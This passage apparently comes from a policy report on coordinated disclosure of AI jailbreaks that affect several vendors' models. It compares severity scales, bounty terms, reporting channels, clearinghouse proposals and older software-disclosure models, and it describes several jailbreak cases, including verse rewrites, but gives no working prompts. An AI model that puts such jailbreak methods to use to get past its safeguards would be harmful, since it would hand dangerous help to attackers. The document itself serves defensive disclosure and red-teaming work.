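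The poetry experiments belong mostly in the middle row, because many models that refused plain requests answered them when they were rewritten as verse. A claim that a jailbreak works on many models is hard to interpret without success rates for the same requests with and without the jailbreak.

The same distinction explains why publicity did little damage in this case. Kahn's article, published on 15 June, put the wording of Amazon's request in its headline, 15 days before Anthropic announced a fix. Fable 5 was offline by then, and other models apparently gave the same help to anyone who asked. If rivals' models had refused to help unless someone used the jailbreak, the same headline would have exposed every rival that had not yet heard of it.

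### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for grading cyber jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. SecurityBrief UK covered the draft on 3 July. Assessors score each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools give the same help | The help is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts |
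| Breadth | The technique works on a single software flaw | It works on many targets, tasks or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill at using language models. A jailbreak that produces a sophisticated exploit after a week of careful prompting would therefore score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because if only a few of the model's many suggestions work, the attacker needs expertise to pick them out.

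The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The assessor can then raise the level but not lower it. Reasons to raise it include a single very dangerous output, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a combination with other known jailbreaks. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or public it is.

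Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. In two hypothetical cases, someone jailbreaks a model into finding the flaw that month, when no other tool can. In a later case, someone does the same with a present-day model, when every scanner detects Log4Shell. The capability gain is then zero and the level falls to CJS-0, although the model has done the same thing each time. Severity on this scale therefore depends on both the jailbreak and the circumstances at the time of the assessment.

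The discoverability axis gives finders an awkward incentive to publish. A jailbreak that a trusted finder reports in confidence can score zero on this axis, while the same jailbreak gets the full score once it is on social media. A vendor that sorts its work by severity would therefore give lower priority to finders who followed the rules. The draft is also unclear about how to score a jailbreak that is easy to find but still confidential. Barton-Cooper kept his prompt private, for example, but Pliny soon found a similar jailbreak independently.

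By Anthropic's own tests, Amazon's finding would have been CJS-0 or close to it. The scale therefore turns the argument Anthropic made against the government on 12 June into a standard. This makes the choice of assessor important, even though the scale may be right and Amazon is among the partners drafting it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that even when FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release, finds a problem, companies dispute its severity and decide alone when to fix it.

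### Whether the scales count vendors

CNAS had published its own proposal on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. It also has four axes:

- Universality is whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, for many in one field, or across several fields.
- Depth is whether it works for a single exchange, a longer conversation, or an agent carrying out a long task.
- Unlocks is how dangerous the resulting help is, from material already available to severe harm otherwise out of reach.
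- Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak, from one sophisticated team to anyone who can read a public post.

Neither proposal has an axis for the number of vendors affected. Anthropic's "breadth" and CNAS's "universality" both measure how many things an attacker can do with one model, so a jailbreak that works on one company's model could receive the same score as one that works on ten companies' models. Under Anthropic's scale, wide transfer can even lower the score, because other models count toward what attackers can already do. An assessor could still choose to raise the level, since the listed reasons for doing so are only examples.

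CNAS does include transfer in the process around its scale. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, to work with the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models across the industry, assess its severity, share information within the government and authorise any public disclosure. CNAS does not explain how finding that a jailbreak affects ten vendors would change its severity rating. Its list of tasks also doesn't include telling those vendors, although it proposes monthly meetings between the two agencies and model providers. Anthropic similarly promised after the episode to notify the government quickly about significant jailbreaks but made no such promise to rivals, though its new program for cyber jailbreak reports lets finders inform other vendors themselves.

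An older scheme does count vendors. 0DIN, a program that pays for jailbreak reports, uses the *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* to give each technique a score from 0 to 10:

score = 10 × (0.25·BV + 0.15·BM + 0.3·RT + 0.3·FD)

BV is the share of tested vendors affected, and BM is the share of tested models affected. RT is the share of subjects an attacker can redirect the technique to, and FD is the average quality of the answers. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that affects 3 of 5 vendors, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with answers of 80% quality, scores 6.95. A technique tested on six vendors scores about 2.1 points higher if it works on all of them instead of one, before counting the extra models. 0DIN also ignores techniques that work only on models from xAI, Mistral AI and Cohere, because it considers those models too likely to break their own rules.

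0DIN's formula has the opposite weakness, because it has no term for capability gain. One of its five standard tests is whether a model will recite the opening of a Harry Potter novel, which is available in any library. A finder deciding whom to tell needs both 0DIN's vendor count and Anthropic's measure of capability gain, because either alone can mislead.

### The baseline problem

Assessors measure capability gain against a baseline, which is the help an attacker could get without the jailbreak. Anthropic's first version of the criteria, on 30 June, included "other, weaker AI models" in the baseline. The later draft refers to scanners, public hacking tools and "comparable publicly deployed resources". Neither version specifies whether to judge a rival's model by its responses to plain requests or to jailbroken ones.

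The choice of baseline can change a rating from the top of the scale to the bottom. Suppose vendors A, B and C have equally capable models, and one jailbreak gets expert-level help from all three that no other tool provides. If that help scores 4 and all other tools score 0, the capability gain over those tools is 4. But if A's staff compare their jailbroken model with B's and C's jailbroken models, the gain is 4 − 4 = 0, so they record CJS-0 and stop. Staff at B and C do the same and get the same result. Each company has a defensible reason to put the report aside, and attackers keep expert-level help from all three.

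If each company compares its jailbroken model with how its rivals respond to plain requests, the gain is 4 − 0 = 4 for all three companies, so they now all treat the report as serious. Only the baseline differs between the two calculations.

Counting jailbroken rivals has some justification, because attackers can use them. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model, and its researchers found both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cheap to jailbreak. While those models remain vulnerable, a fix at one strong vendor does little to stop an attacker who needs only what they can provide. The value of a vendor's fix depends on the best model the attacker can still use, so the vendor may be right to conclude that its own fix would achieve little. But disclosure decisions should turn on how much all the affected vendors could achieve by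 acting together, and separate scores don't measure that.

A better baseline would include only the help that will remain after every affected vendor has had a fair chance to respond. That covers search engines, textbooks, and answers that other models give without a jailbreak. It also covers open-weight models, even those trained to refuse, because users can remove the refusals. It excludes a rival's closed model that fails only against the newly reported jailbreak, since the rival can still fix it. Closed models with well-known weaknesses that their developers have left open for months are harder to classify. Treating those weaknesses as permanent is realistic, but it lets one careless vendor lower the severity ratings of everyone else's jailbreaks.

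The baseline also changes over time, and the score doesn't reflect why. In Anthropic's example, Log4Shell's level falls partly because scanners now detect the flaw. A level would fall to the same CJS-0 if three more companies released equally capable models with weak safeguards, even though that would help attackers and not defenders. Moussouris expected many foreign and open-weight systems to match Fable and Mythos within months. On that forecast, a jailbreak rated critical in June could be rated informational by winter without anyone being safer.

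The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) had already called baselining an open question that might need common practices across the industry. One remedy is to have a single assessor score a jailbreak once for all affected vendors, using a baseline they have agreed on. CNAS's proposal could provide this through CAISI and the NSA, at least for companies willing to work with the US government. Chinese vendors, whose models were among those most vulnerable to several of the jailbreaks in earlier tests, seem unlikely to take part.

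### Proposals since July

The comparison with software has shaped the debate since the draft appeared. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's proposal with two decades of experience ranking software flaws. The best-known system, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. Some other systems estimate how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw, and others help each organisation decide how to respond. The last type best suits jailbreaks that transfer between models, since the same jailbreak may need an urgent repair at one vendor and no action at another.

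In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, proposed its own rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system resembles CVSS and grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. The proposal is a step toward one shared score, which Anthropic could not establish alone. Its value for jailbreaks that transfer depends on what scope covers. If scope counts only attack tasks, as breadth does in Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak that works on ten vendors' models could rate no higher than one that works on a single vendor's.

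## Surveys of reporting channels, single-vendor bounties and coordinators

A severity rating helps only the vendors that receive the report. Someone whose jailbreak works on ten companies' models has to find out which companies accept such reports, what each one asks the finder to sign, and whether anyone will pass the report on to the others.

### What 264 vendors' policies cover

The broadest evidence comes from Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, a revised and retitled version of their survey of AI vendors. They took 264 vendors from product lists in nine AI categories published by Gartner, a market research firm. The vendors ranged from developers of large models to firms that sell data science software. For each one, the researchers checked the standard file in which websites list security contacts, the main bug bounty platforms and web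 search results, and then the vendor's own site.

About 40% of the vendors paid for reports of flaws. Another 16% accepted reports under a written policy but paid nothing, 8% gave only a contact address, and 36% had no channel. The 36% figure probably overstates how hard it is to report flaws to the companies that matter most for jailbreaks. Only 8% of model providers lacked a channel, compared with 68% of data science and machine learning platforms, whose products are harder for attackers to reach.

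A vendor with a reporting channel may not accept jailbreaks. Only 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The table shows how many accepted or excluded some of the main types.

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data the user should not see | 9 | 0 |
| Copying the model itself | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
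| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Eleven vendors took a position on jailbreaks, and eight excluded them. The other 253 took no position, so the table does not show whether most AI vendors refuse jailbreak reports. Some may accept them in practice. For example, the vendor of the coding tool Cursor has fixed prompt injection flaws although its policy does not mention AI. Another 49 vendors with no AI terms of their own use bounty platforms whose forms include a category for AI flaws.

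Many applications run on another company's model, so the firm that receives a report may be unable to fix the underlying flaw. Piao and colleagues recommend that such firms either forward reports to the model's developer or disclose whose model they use. If a firm does neither, the report cannot reach the developer.

The survey covers policy changes up to August 2025, so it predates several of the programs described below. It also leaves out small companies that build on ready-made AI components. A preliminary look suggested that these companies had not begun to address AI flaws in their policies, so the share of businesses that are hard to warn about a flaw is probably higher than the survey's figure.

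### Why vendors exclude jailbreaks

Google's stated reasons are that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. OpenAI has argued that such problems are not standalone flaws that a company can fix directly. Other vendors exclude various AI problems because they cannot reproduce them consistently, see no security impact in the reports, or consider the behaviour normal for a language model.

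The argument about the user's session comes from ordinary software security, where a bug that affects only the person exploiting it usually harms nobody else. It applies poorly to jailbreaks, because someone who gets weapon instructions from a model may use them to harm people outside the session.

Reproducibility is a smaller obstacle than it seems. *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a program that accepts prompt injections that hijack a user's agent if they work at least half the time. OpenAI could set a similar threshold for jailbreaks, but the program excludes them, apart from occasional private campaigns on particular harms. It also rules out jailbreaks that only produce rude language or information that a search engine would find, which amounts to a test of capability gain.

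The argument about fixes is stronger. Peng and colleagues could block new jailbreaks of a known type after seeing one example, but Nasr and colleagues got past most published defences by adapting their attacks. A vendor that paid for every variation might spend a lot without making its model much safer. That is a reason to limit payments, but the vendor could still accept unpaid reports.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that a company might prefer not to acknowledge a report because of the legal risk. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer's records of its models' risks could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. This motive is plausible, but they do not show that it explains any particular company's silence.

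They also tried the reporting tools that Google offers inside its products instead of a disclosure program. One is a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe", and the other is a form for content that breaks the law in the user's country. Users could report a particular answer with either tool but could not describe the method that produced it, and neither tool guaranteed that Google would act.

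### Terms at OpenAI and Anthropic

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks. The two companies' terms differ mainly in what the finder is paid and whom the finder may tell.

| Program | What it covers | Payment | Telling the public | Telling other vendors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks in biology | $50,000 | Barred by a confidentiality agreement | Legally unclear |
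| Anthropic weapons bounty | Universal jailbreaks on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Up to $25,000 in 2025 | Only with Anthropic's consent | Legally unclear |
| Anthropic cyber jailbreak program | Jailbreaks that get help with hacking from Claude Fable 5 | None | Allowed once the timing is agreed | Explicitly allowed |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person who found a single prompt that got the model to answer five biology questions without triggering moderation. Its confidentiality agreement covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a permanent private program and doubled the reward. Applicants still have to be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement.

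Anthropic has run similar programs since 2024. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists one from August 2024 that paid up to $15,000 and one from May 2025 that stayed open for about a week. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes the 2025 round, which offered up to $25,000 for verified universal jailbreaks of an unreleased system. According to the terms that Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote, participants in Anthropic's program may not disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without the company's express consent.

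The cyber program began after the Fable 5 suspension. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement. They can publish it once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and they can report it to other affected vendors. Anthropic announced the program alongside its draft severity scale and reviews the submissions itself.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the contrast to pressure from the US government, which had just forced Anthropic to show that it could handle cyber jailbreaks. The difference in subject could also explain some of it. The answers from a successful biology jailbreak may be dangerous in themselves, and publishing the test questions would let people prepare for them.

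That danger is a good reason to keep the details from the public, but not from a rival whose model gives the same answers. If a jailbreak gets help with a biological weapon from five companies' models and the finder reports it to one, the other four need a warning more urgently than they would for a hacking script. The current terms are least clear about warning other vendors in the field where the harm could be greatest. They also reward staying quiet, since the two programs that pay are the only two that restrict what the finder may share.

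Anthropic also has a general reporting route with different terms. Its public security bounty policy, in the version dated May 2026, excludes jailbreaks but gives an email address for reporting them. Under the policy, Anthropic asks finders not to tell anyone else about a flaw until the company confirms in writing, but promises never to restrict reports of "similar vulnerabilities in other organizations' services". Because the bounty excludes jailbreaks, it is unclear whether that promise protects someone who reports one by email.

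Until that month, Anthropic (2026) asked anyone whose discovery affected several AI services to report it separately to each organisation. Finders may still do this under the new policy, but Anthropic no longer asks them to.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that someone outside the bounties has nowhere safe to disclose a weapons jailbreak directly to developers. That claim is too strong for Anthropic, which has the email address and, according to the forum post, announced a public form for universal jailbreaks in 2025. But such a finder lacks a clear commitment from the company about when it will reply and what the finder may do afterwards.

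Anthropic makes firmer commitments when it finds the flaw itself. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers software flaws it finds in other people's products. From January 2027 it aims to publish details after 30 days for the more serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, or sooner if a patch appears. If a maintainer does not reply within 15 days, Anthropic will try to bring in an outside coordinator and publish when the deadline passes. When one problem affects many projects, it aims to inform every maintainer before the public.

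These rules don't transfer directly to jailbreaks, which are harder to fix than most software flaws. But the rule about problems that affect many projects would suit a jailbreak that affects many vendors, and Anthropic's weapons bounty has no equivalent rule.

### How a report reaches several vendors

*FLARE-AI* compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Eight had some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations, but the researchers found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. People who had found flaws in several developers' models repeatedly asked the researchers where to report them, and the answer was often several places, each with its own form.

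Anthropic's form had 5 required fields, Google's 8 or 9, OpenAI's form for harmful content 6 to 9, and CERT/CC's 13. Someone who filled in all four would answer 32 to 36 required questions, many of them overlapping.

Four routes can carry one report to several vendors.

| Route | Who hears | Who pays | Who can be left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Vendors it identifies as affected, then the public | The US government funds it, and finders receive nothing | Vendors it cannot identify or reach |
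| FLARE-AI | Recipients the finder selects | Nobody pays the finder | Vendors the finder did not test or select |
| 0DIN | Affected vendors and paying customers, then the public | 0DIN pays finders and charges customers | Everyone else until publication |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Member companies | Non-members |

CERT/CC accepts reports about any company's system and lets finders stay anonymous. It has no commercial reason to delay publication or favour a vendor. But it may reach one vendor weeks after another, as happened in the Inception case, and it has little power to make vendors respond.

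FLARE-AI leaves more of the work to the finder but makes that work easier. The finder first answers yes or no to whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could misuse it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which has to go to the proper authorities instead. The form then shows only the relevant questions, six of which are required. It produces a report that other organisations' software can read, which the finder can download or send to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases. If the finder names an affected model, the system adds its developer to the list of recipients.

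The tool therefore helps most when the finder already knows where the jailbreak works. Someone who has tested three models will reach three developers automatically, but has to decide whether to include others whose models they only suspect are vulnerable. FLARE-AI also cannot make vendors act on types of reports they exclude. A report it delivers to SpaceXAI, for example, may get only the automated reply that Barton-Cooper received.

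Mozilla's 0DIN pays people for jailbreaks and coordinates with the affected vendors. Its *Public Disclosures* page lists 92 published reports and 767 hidden ones. 0DIN sells customers "hundreds of days of early access" to reports that it says vendors are using to fix their systems. The ten published jailbreaks at the top of the list each affect several models, and 0DIN rates them all low in severity.

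This business model gives finders a buyer for jailbreaks that vendors' own programs exclude, and customers can use the reports to protect their products. But customers are paying for time before publication, so 0DIN has a commercial reason to keep reports private longer. Hundreds of days is far longer than the usual embargo of 30 to 90 days. Access must also be paid for, so small firms running outdated models are among the least likely to have it.

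The fourth route runs between companies and does not involve the finder. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, can share such information under an agreement the Forum arranged. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement. In principle, it could make up for the confidentiality terms in the bounties, since OpenAI could tell Google about a jailbreak that the finder is not allowed to mention. A finder cannot tell whether this has happened, so cannot know whether keeping quiet has left other vendors exposed.

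### Chinese and open-weight developers

Little is publicly known about what Chinese developers receive through any of these routes. DeepSeek's reply to CERT/CC about Inception shows that a US coordinator can notify a Chinese company on the same day as its American rivals and get an answer, but that is only one case.

The other routes are less promising. None of the 12 systems compared for *FLARE-AI* belongs to a Chinese organisation. The researchers consulted seven AI companies (Hugging Face, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Cohere, Meta and NVIDIA) and acknowledge that they spoke mainly to North American and European organisations. A finder can still send a report directly to a Chinese company, but has less reason to expect it to be ready to receive one. This matters because DeepSeek's models were among the most vulnerable in the poetry tests and in Barton-Cooper's.

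Developers of open-weight models can receive reports in the same way as other vendors. Meta, for example, was among those CERT/CC notified and those consulted about FLARE-AI. Warning users is harder, because no developer has a list of everyone who has downloaded its model. Hugging Face, which hosts many of these models and helped develop FLARE-AI, could in principle put a warning where people download them, but it would reach new users more reliably than businesses that downloaded their copy a year ago.

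### Proposals for a central body

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and colleagues in software security, machine learning, law, social science and policy, calls for standard report forms, wider bounty programs, and coordination centres for flaws that transfer between many developers' systems. FLARE-AI, which Longpre also led, provides a standard form and delivers the reports. It isn't a coordination centre, because it has no staff to check whether a jailbreak works, set a publication date or press a vendor that ignores a report.

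The clearinghouse Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe would check finders' identities, accept reports all year and grade each jailbreak against a rubric written with the leading developers. It would notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time, under an embargo with a fixed limit. It would also help the developers share fixes, for example by hosting examples for training classifiers. After the embargo, the finder could publish with credit and would receive a reward funded by the participating companies.

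If a reader found that the quiz trick worked on several publishers' assistants, for instance, the reader would submit it once to the clearinghouse. The clearinghouse would notify every affected publisher on the same morning, and each could train its filter on the same examples. Someone would still have to try the trick on all the other assistants to learn which publishers were affected. The clearinghouse would be better placed to do that than the reader, whose testing might break several companies' rules.

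The proposal also changes how a coordinator can put pressure on developers. In software, the threat of publication pushes slow vendors to act. That threat is weaker for a dangerous jailbreak, because publishing the text would hurt the public more than the vendor. The clearinghouse would instead publish figures for each model, such as how many jailbreaks it received, how severe they were and how long the developer took to fix them. This would make developers that ignore reports look bad without revealing any method, although attackers could also use the figures to see which models are slow to improve.

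A clearinghouse would take time to build, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave also list changes that companies could make immediately. Confidentiality agreements could cover full prompts and harmful answers but let finders describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They could also let finders tell governments and other affected developers. Allowing finders to tell other developers would by itself remove the main obstacle to wider disclosure in the existing bounties, and it requires only a change of wording. Companies could also publish their grading rubrics and let finders appeal to an independent expert.

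CNAS wants US government agencies to do much of the same work. An independent body might more easily win the trust of foreign developers, but government agencies would have more authority over American ones.

### Leaks, rivals and admission

Each additional recipient of a jailbreak is another place it can leak from. With a central store, one break-in could expose everything, and *FLARE-AI* acknowledges that such a store would attract attackers. The extortionist in Anthropic's misuse report was apparently already collecting submissions to bug-reporting programs. FLARE-AI avoids the problem by keeping no copies, but a clearinghouse that hosts training examples could not do the same.

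A clearinghouse could reduce the risk of leaks by running each jailbreak itself and sending the text only to developers whose models fail. It could also delete reports once the developers have fixed the problem, but it would then lose a permanent set of tests for new models. It has to weigh the remaining risk against the chance that attackers already have the jailbreak. Pliny independently developed a jailbreak much like Barton-Cooper's soon afterwards, so withholding a report from a vendor may leave it no safer than sending the report through a channel that leaks.

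A publisher that receives the quiz trick could also use it on a rival's assistant and show the results to the rival's customers. AI developers like to advertise how well their models withstand testing, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, so evidence of a competitor's weakness has commercial value. The coordinator could limit this by not telling each recipient which other models failed. The recipient could still test those models itself, but it could do the same with the many jailbreaks already public.

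Paying for jailbreaks gives companies another reason not to share them. If OpenAI pays $50,000 for a jailbreak and passes it on, its rivals get the same protection free. Joint funding would solve this, because every participant would pay for what it receives. But it would also make the clearinghouse financially dependent on the companies it grades, which would share an interest in mild ratings. An appeals process and published statistics would help expose overly mild ratings, and some money from governments or foundations would also help.

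The hardest decisions concern who may take part. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would verify the people who submit jailbreaks but say less about which companies may receive them. Existing programs already exclude some finders, and Anthropic's public bounty, for example, is closed to people who live in countries under US sanctions. If a clearinghouse excluded Chinese developers, the makers of some of the most vulnerable models would get no warning, but if it included them, it might lose the support of US officials.

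Telling governments at the same time as vendors could also discourage companies from taking part. After Amazon's call about Fable 5, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw two models. Developers may hesitate to join a scheme that automatically sends such reports to the same officials unless the government first agrees how it will respond.

Small companies have the opposite problem, since nobody is likely to object to them but few are equipped to take part. *FLARE-AI* expects its machine-readable reports to favour larger organisations with staff to connect the reports to their own systems. A coordinator could send smaller firms a retrained guard model without the jailbreak itself, which would require much less vetting.

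## Models of disclosure when several vendors are affected

For more than twenty years, legal scholars and economists have studied whether people who find software flaws should publish them or keep them private. In their models, the right choice depends on certain facts, several of which are different for jailbreaks.

### When secrecy helps

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) argues that two opposing slogans suit different circumstances. Programmers say there is "no security through obscurity", because outsiders who can inspect a system help to improve it, while soldiers say "loose lips sink ships". In his model, the effect of disclosure depends on how far it reveals to attackers a weakness they would have missed, and how far it helps defenders by teaching them a fix or alerting more of them. The table gives the four combinations of these factors, with a type of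 jailbreak that would fit each.

| Swire's name for the case | Help to attackers | Help to defenders | A jailbreak that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open source | Little | A lot | Attackers already share it privately, but vendors have not seen it |
| Military | A lot | Little | It works mainly on services that nobody maintains |
| Information sharing | A lot | A lot | It is new and works on several leading models |
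| Public domain | Little | Little | It obtains help that other models give without a jailbreak |

In the information-sharing case, the obvious policy is to tell only the defenders, but whether that is possible depends on who they are. Swire concludes that secrecy suits a military setting, where commanders can authenticate the people on their side and order them to act. He finds that openness works better when there are many third-party users, no way to reach only the friendly ones, and no authority to make them put defences in place. When a jailbreak transfers, both situations can arise at once, because the leading vendors are few and easy to identify, while thousands of smaller firms run models that the finder has never heard of. The finder may therefore need to warn the two groups in different ways.

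Swire also considers how often attackers can try. An earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), describes a pit covered with leaves on the path to his house. The pit may catch the first trespasser, but anyone who hears about it will step around it. Attackers can easily probe firewalls and mass-market software, learn from each attempt and tell one another, so hidden defences in computing quickly become ineffective.

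Like firewalls, chatbots can be attacked repeatedly, since anyone can keep rewording a request. Attackers can also practise on an open-weight model, where no vendor sees the attempts, and the jailbreaks they find may also work on vendors' models. Swire's answer to repeated attacks is to change defences unpredictably, so that attackers can't use what they learned from earlier attempts. Vendors get some of this protection simply by having different safeguards. If a clearinghouse persuaded all of them to install the same filter, a way past it would work everywhere, so they would do better to share examples of a jailbreak and build their own filters from them.

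According to *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004), Swire's model rates its variables as high or low, without numbers. It can therefore show which considerations matter but not how to weigh them when they conflict.

### How long to wait

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, study how the time a disclosure policy gives a vendor to release a patch affects how quickly the vendor produces it and how good it is. The vendor pays for the patch, while its customers bear much of the harm from delay, so without a deadline the vendor has a reason to be slow. If the deadline is too short, attackers learn of the flaw before customers have a remedy. A coordinator who sets the date therefore has to consider how the vendor will respond to it, as well as how long the engineering takes.

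When several vendors share a flaw, it is normally published on a single date, although the vendors work at different speeds. In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) compared flaws shared by different numbers of vendors. They found that the time a vendor took to patch depended on both the direct rivals and the companies in other markets that shared the flaw.

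Competition should put less pressure on developers to fix jailbreaks than to fix ordinary flaws, because buyers can rarely see who has fixed a jailbreak, as the Inception notice showed. Buyers also have less reason to care about jailbreaks, since the victims may be strangers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose publishing how long each developer takes to fix jailbreaks, which would supply some of the missing pressure.

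### Why AI research may favour attackers

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warned AI researchers against adopting software security's disclosure practices without checking that they fit. They were responding to a 2019 dispute over OpenAI's decision to withhold the larger versions of GPT-2, a text-generating model, for fear of misuse. OpenAI called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure". Its critics also borrowed from software security, arguing that attackers would build their own version anyway and that defenders needed the model to prepare. Two master's students rebuilt GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile.

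Shevlane and Dafoe argue that disclosure suits software because vendors can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and it reaches users easily. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw on their own, so they learn less from publication. These conditions often do not hold for misuse of AI, because it exploits social habits. For example, criminals used synthetic speech to imitate a company's chief executive on the telephone, relying on people's trust in a familiar voice, which no update can remove. Software that detects fakes is only a partial answer, because attackers can train their own systems to evade it.

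They tentatively conclude that publication worsens misuse in a significant fraction of cases in AI, and more often than in computer security. The conclusion covers only security, and they leave other benefits of open research, such as scientific progress, to be weighed separately.

Jailbreaks fall somewhere between a software bug and a cloned voice, since vendors can update closed models centrally but seldom fix the problem completely. For downloaded copies of open-weight models, a better comparison is another of Shevlane and Dafoe's examples, a 2003 paper that showed how to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only fully effective remedy was to replace the master-key system, which each building's owner would have had to do separately.

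Shevlane and Dafoe's framework also predicts that publication mainly helps attackers of middling skill, in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", because highly skilled attackers would have found the method anyway and the least skilled cannot use it. Ready-made tools extend this zone to less skilled attackers. A jailbreak that works when pasted helps nearly anyone who can use a chatbot, whereas a general description helps only people who can rebuild the text. Mid-sized defenders similarly gain most from publication, since the largest vendors may already know about the weakness from their own testing and the smallest firms may be unable to act on it.

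Finders often argue that someone else will soon publish anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe would leave this argument out of the decision, because if every researcher acted on it, the whole field would publish. They ask researchers to choose the policy they would want everyone to follow. Discovery by attackers still counts, because restraint among researchers cannot prevent it.

### How often someone else finds the same flaw

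Keeping a flaw secret protects users less if attackers are likely to find it themselves. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models this as a game between software vendors, their users and a hacker, in which releasing an update also reveals the flaw it repairs. In this model, disclosure can be the best policy only if the hacker's cost of searching for an unknown flaw is small.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) estimated how often people independently find the same software flaw. Overall, the rate was 12.7%, above the 1% to 9% reported in earlier work. It was 10.8% for Google's Chrome browser between 2009 and 2017 and 21.9% for the Android operating system in 2016 and 2017. For both products, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure. If jailbreaks follow this pattern, a finder who spends the first month looking for the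 right contacts misses the period when a warning is most useful.

Language models seem to have made duplicate reports of the same flaw more common. In a mailing-list discussion titled "Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age", Bagnall (2026), a developer of the Samba file-sharing software, estimated that perhaps a third of the project's valid security bugs are now reported more than once. Clemens Lang, another participant, described independent groups that used language models and reported the same flaw while it was under embargo. Jeremy Stanley was tempted to treat every flaw found with a language model as trivial to find and to stop embargoing such flaws. Coopersmith (2026) replied that other maintainers facing similar floods of reports, including those of the Linux kernel, seemed to agree.

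These are maintainers' impressions of their own projects, so the difference between 12.7% and a third is not a measured trend. For jailbreaks, there are individual cases, such as the jailbreak Pliny developed soon after Barton-Cooper's, but no rate.

Even an accurate rediscovery rate would not be enough for a finder to decide about disclosure, because the finder also needs to know how many attackers already have the jailbreak. A 12.7% rate means that about one flaw in eight had a second finder, not that 12.7% of attackers knew about any given flaw.

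### The best model still vulnerable

The most important assumption that fails for jailbreaks is that each vendor's repair protects somebody, whatever other vendors do. Models of software disclosure rarely need to state it. When a browser company repairs a flaw, its own customers become safer even if a rival leaves the same flaw open, so the benefits of repairs add up. An attacker with a jailbreak, however, wants help from a model and can get it from any capable model that will give it. If one vendor fixes its model, the people at risk are safer only to the extent that the next-best vulnerable model is less useful to the attacker.

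An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. The same jailbreak works on models from vendors A, B and C, and attackers use the best model that is still vulnerable. If every attacker had the jailbreak, they would cause 10 units of harm a day with A's model, 9 with B's or 4 with C's. While the jailbreak is private, 5% of attackers have it because they found it themselves or got it from one another, and publication raises that share to 60%. C has no reporting channel and learns of the jailbreak only from publication.

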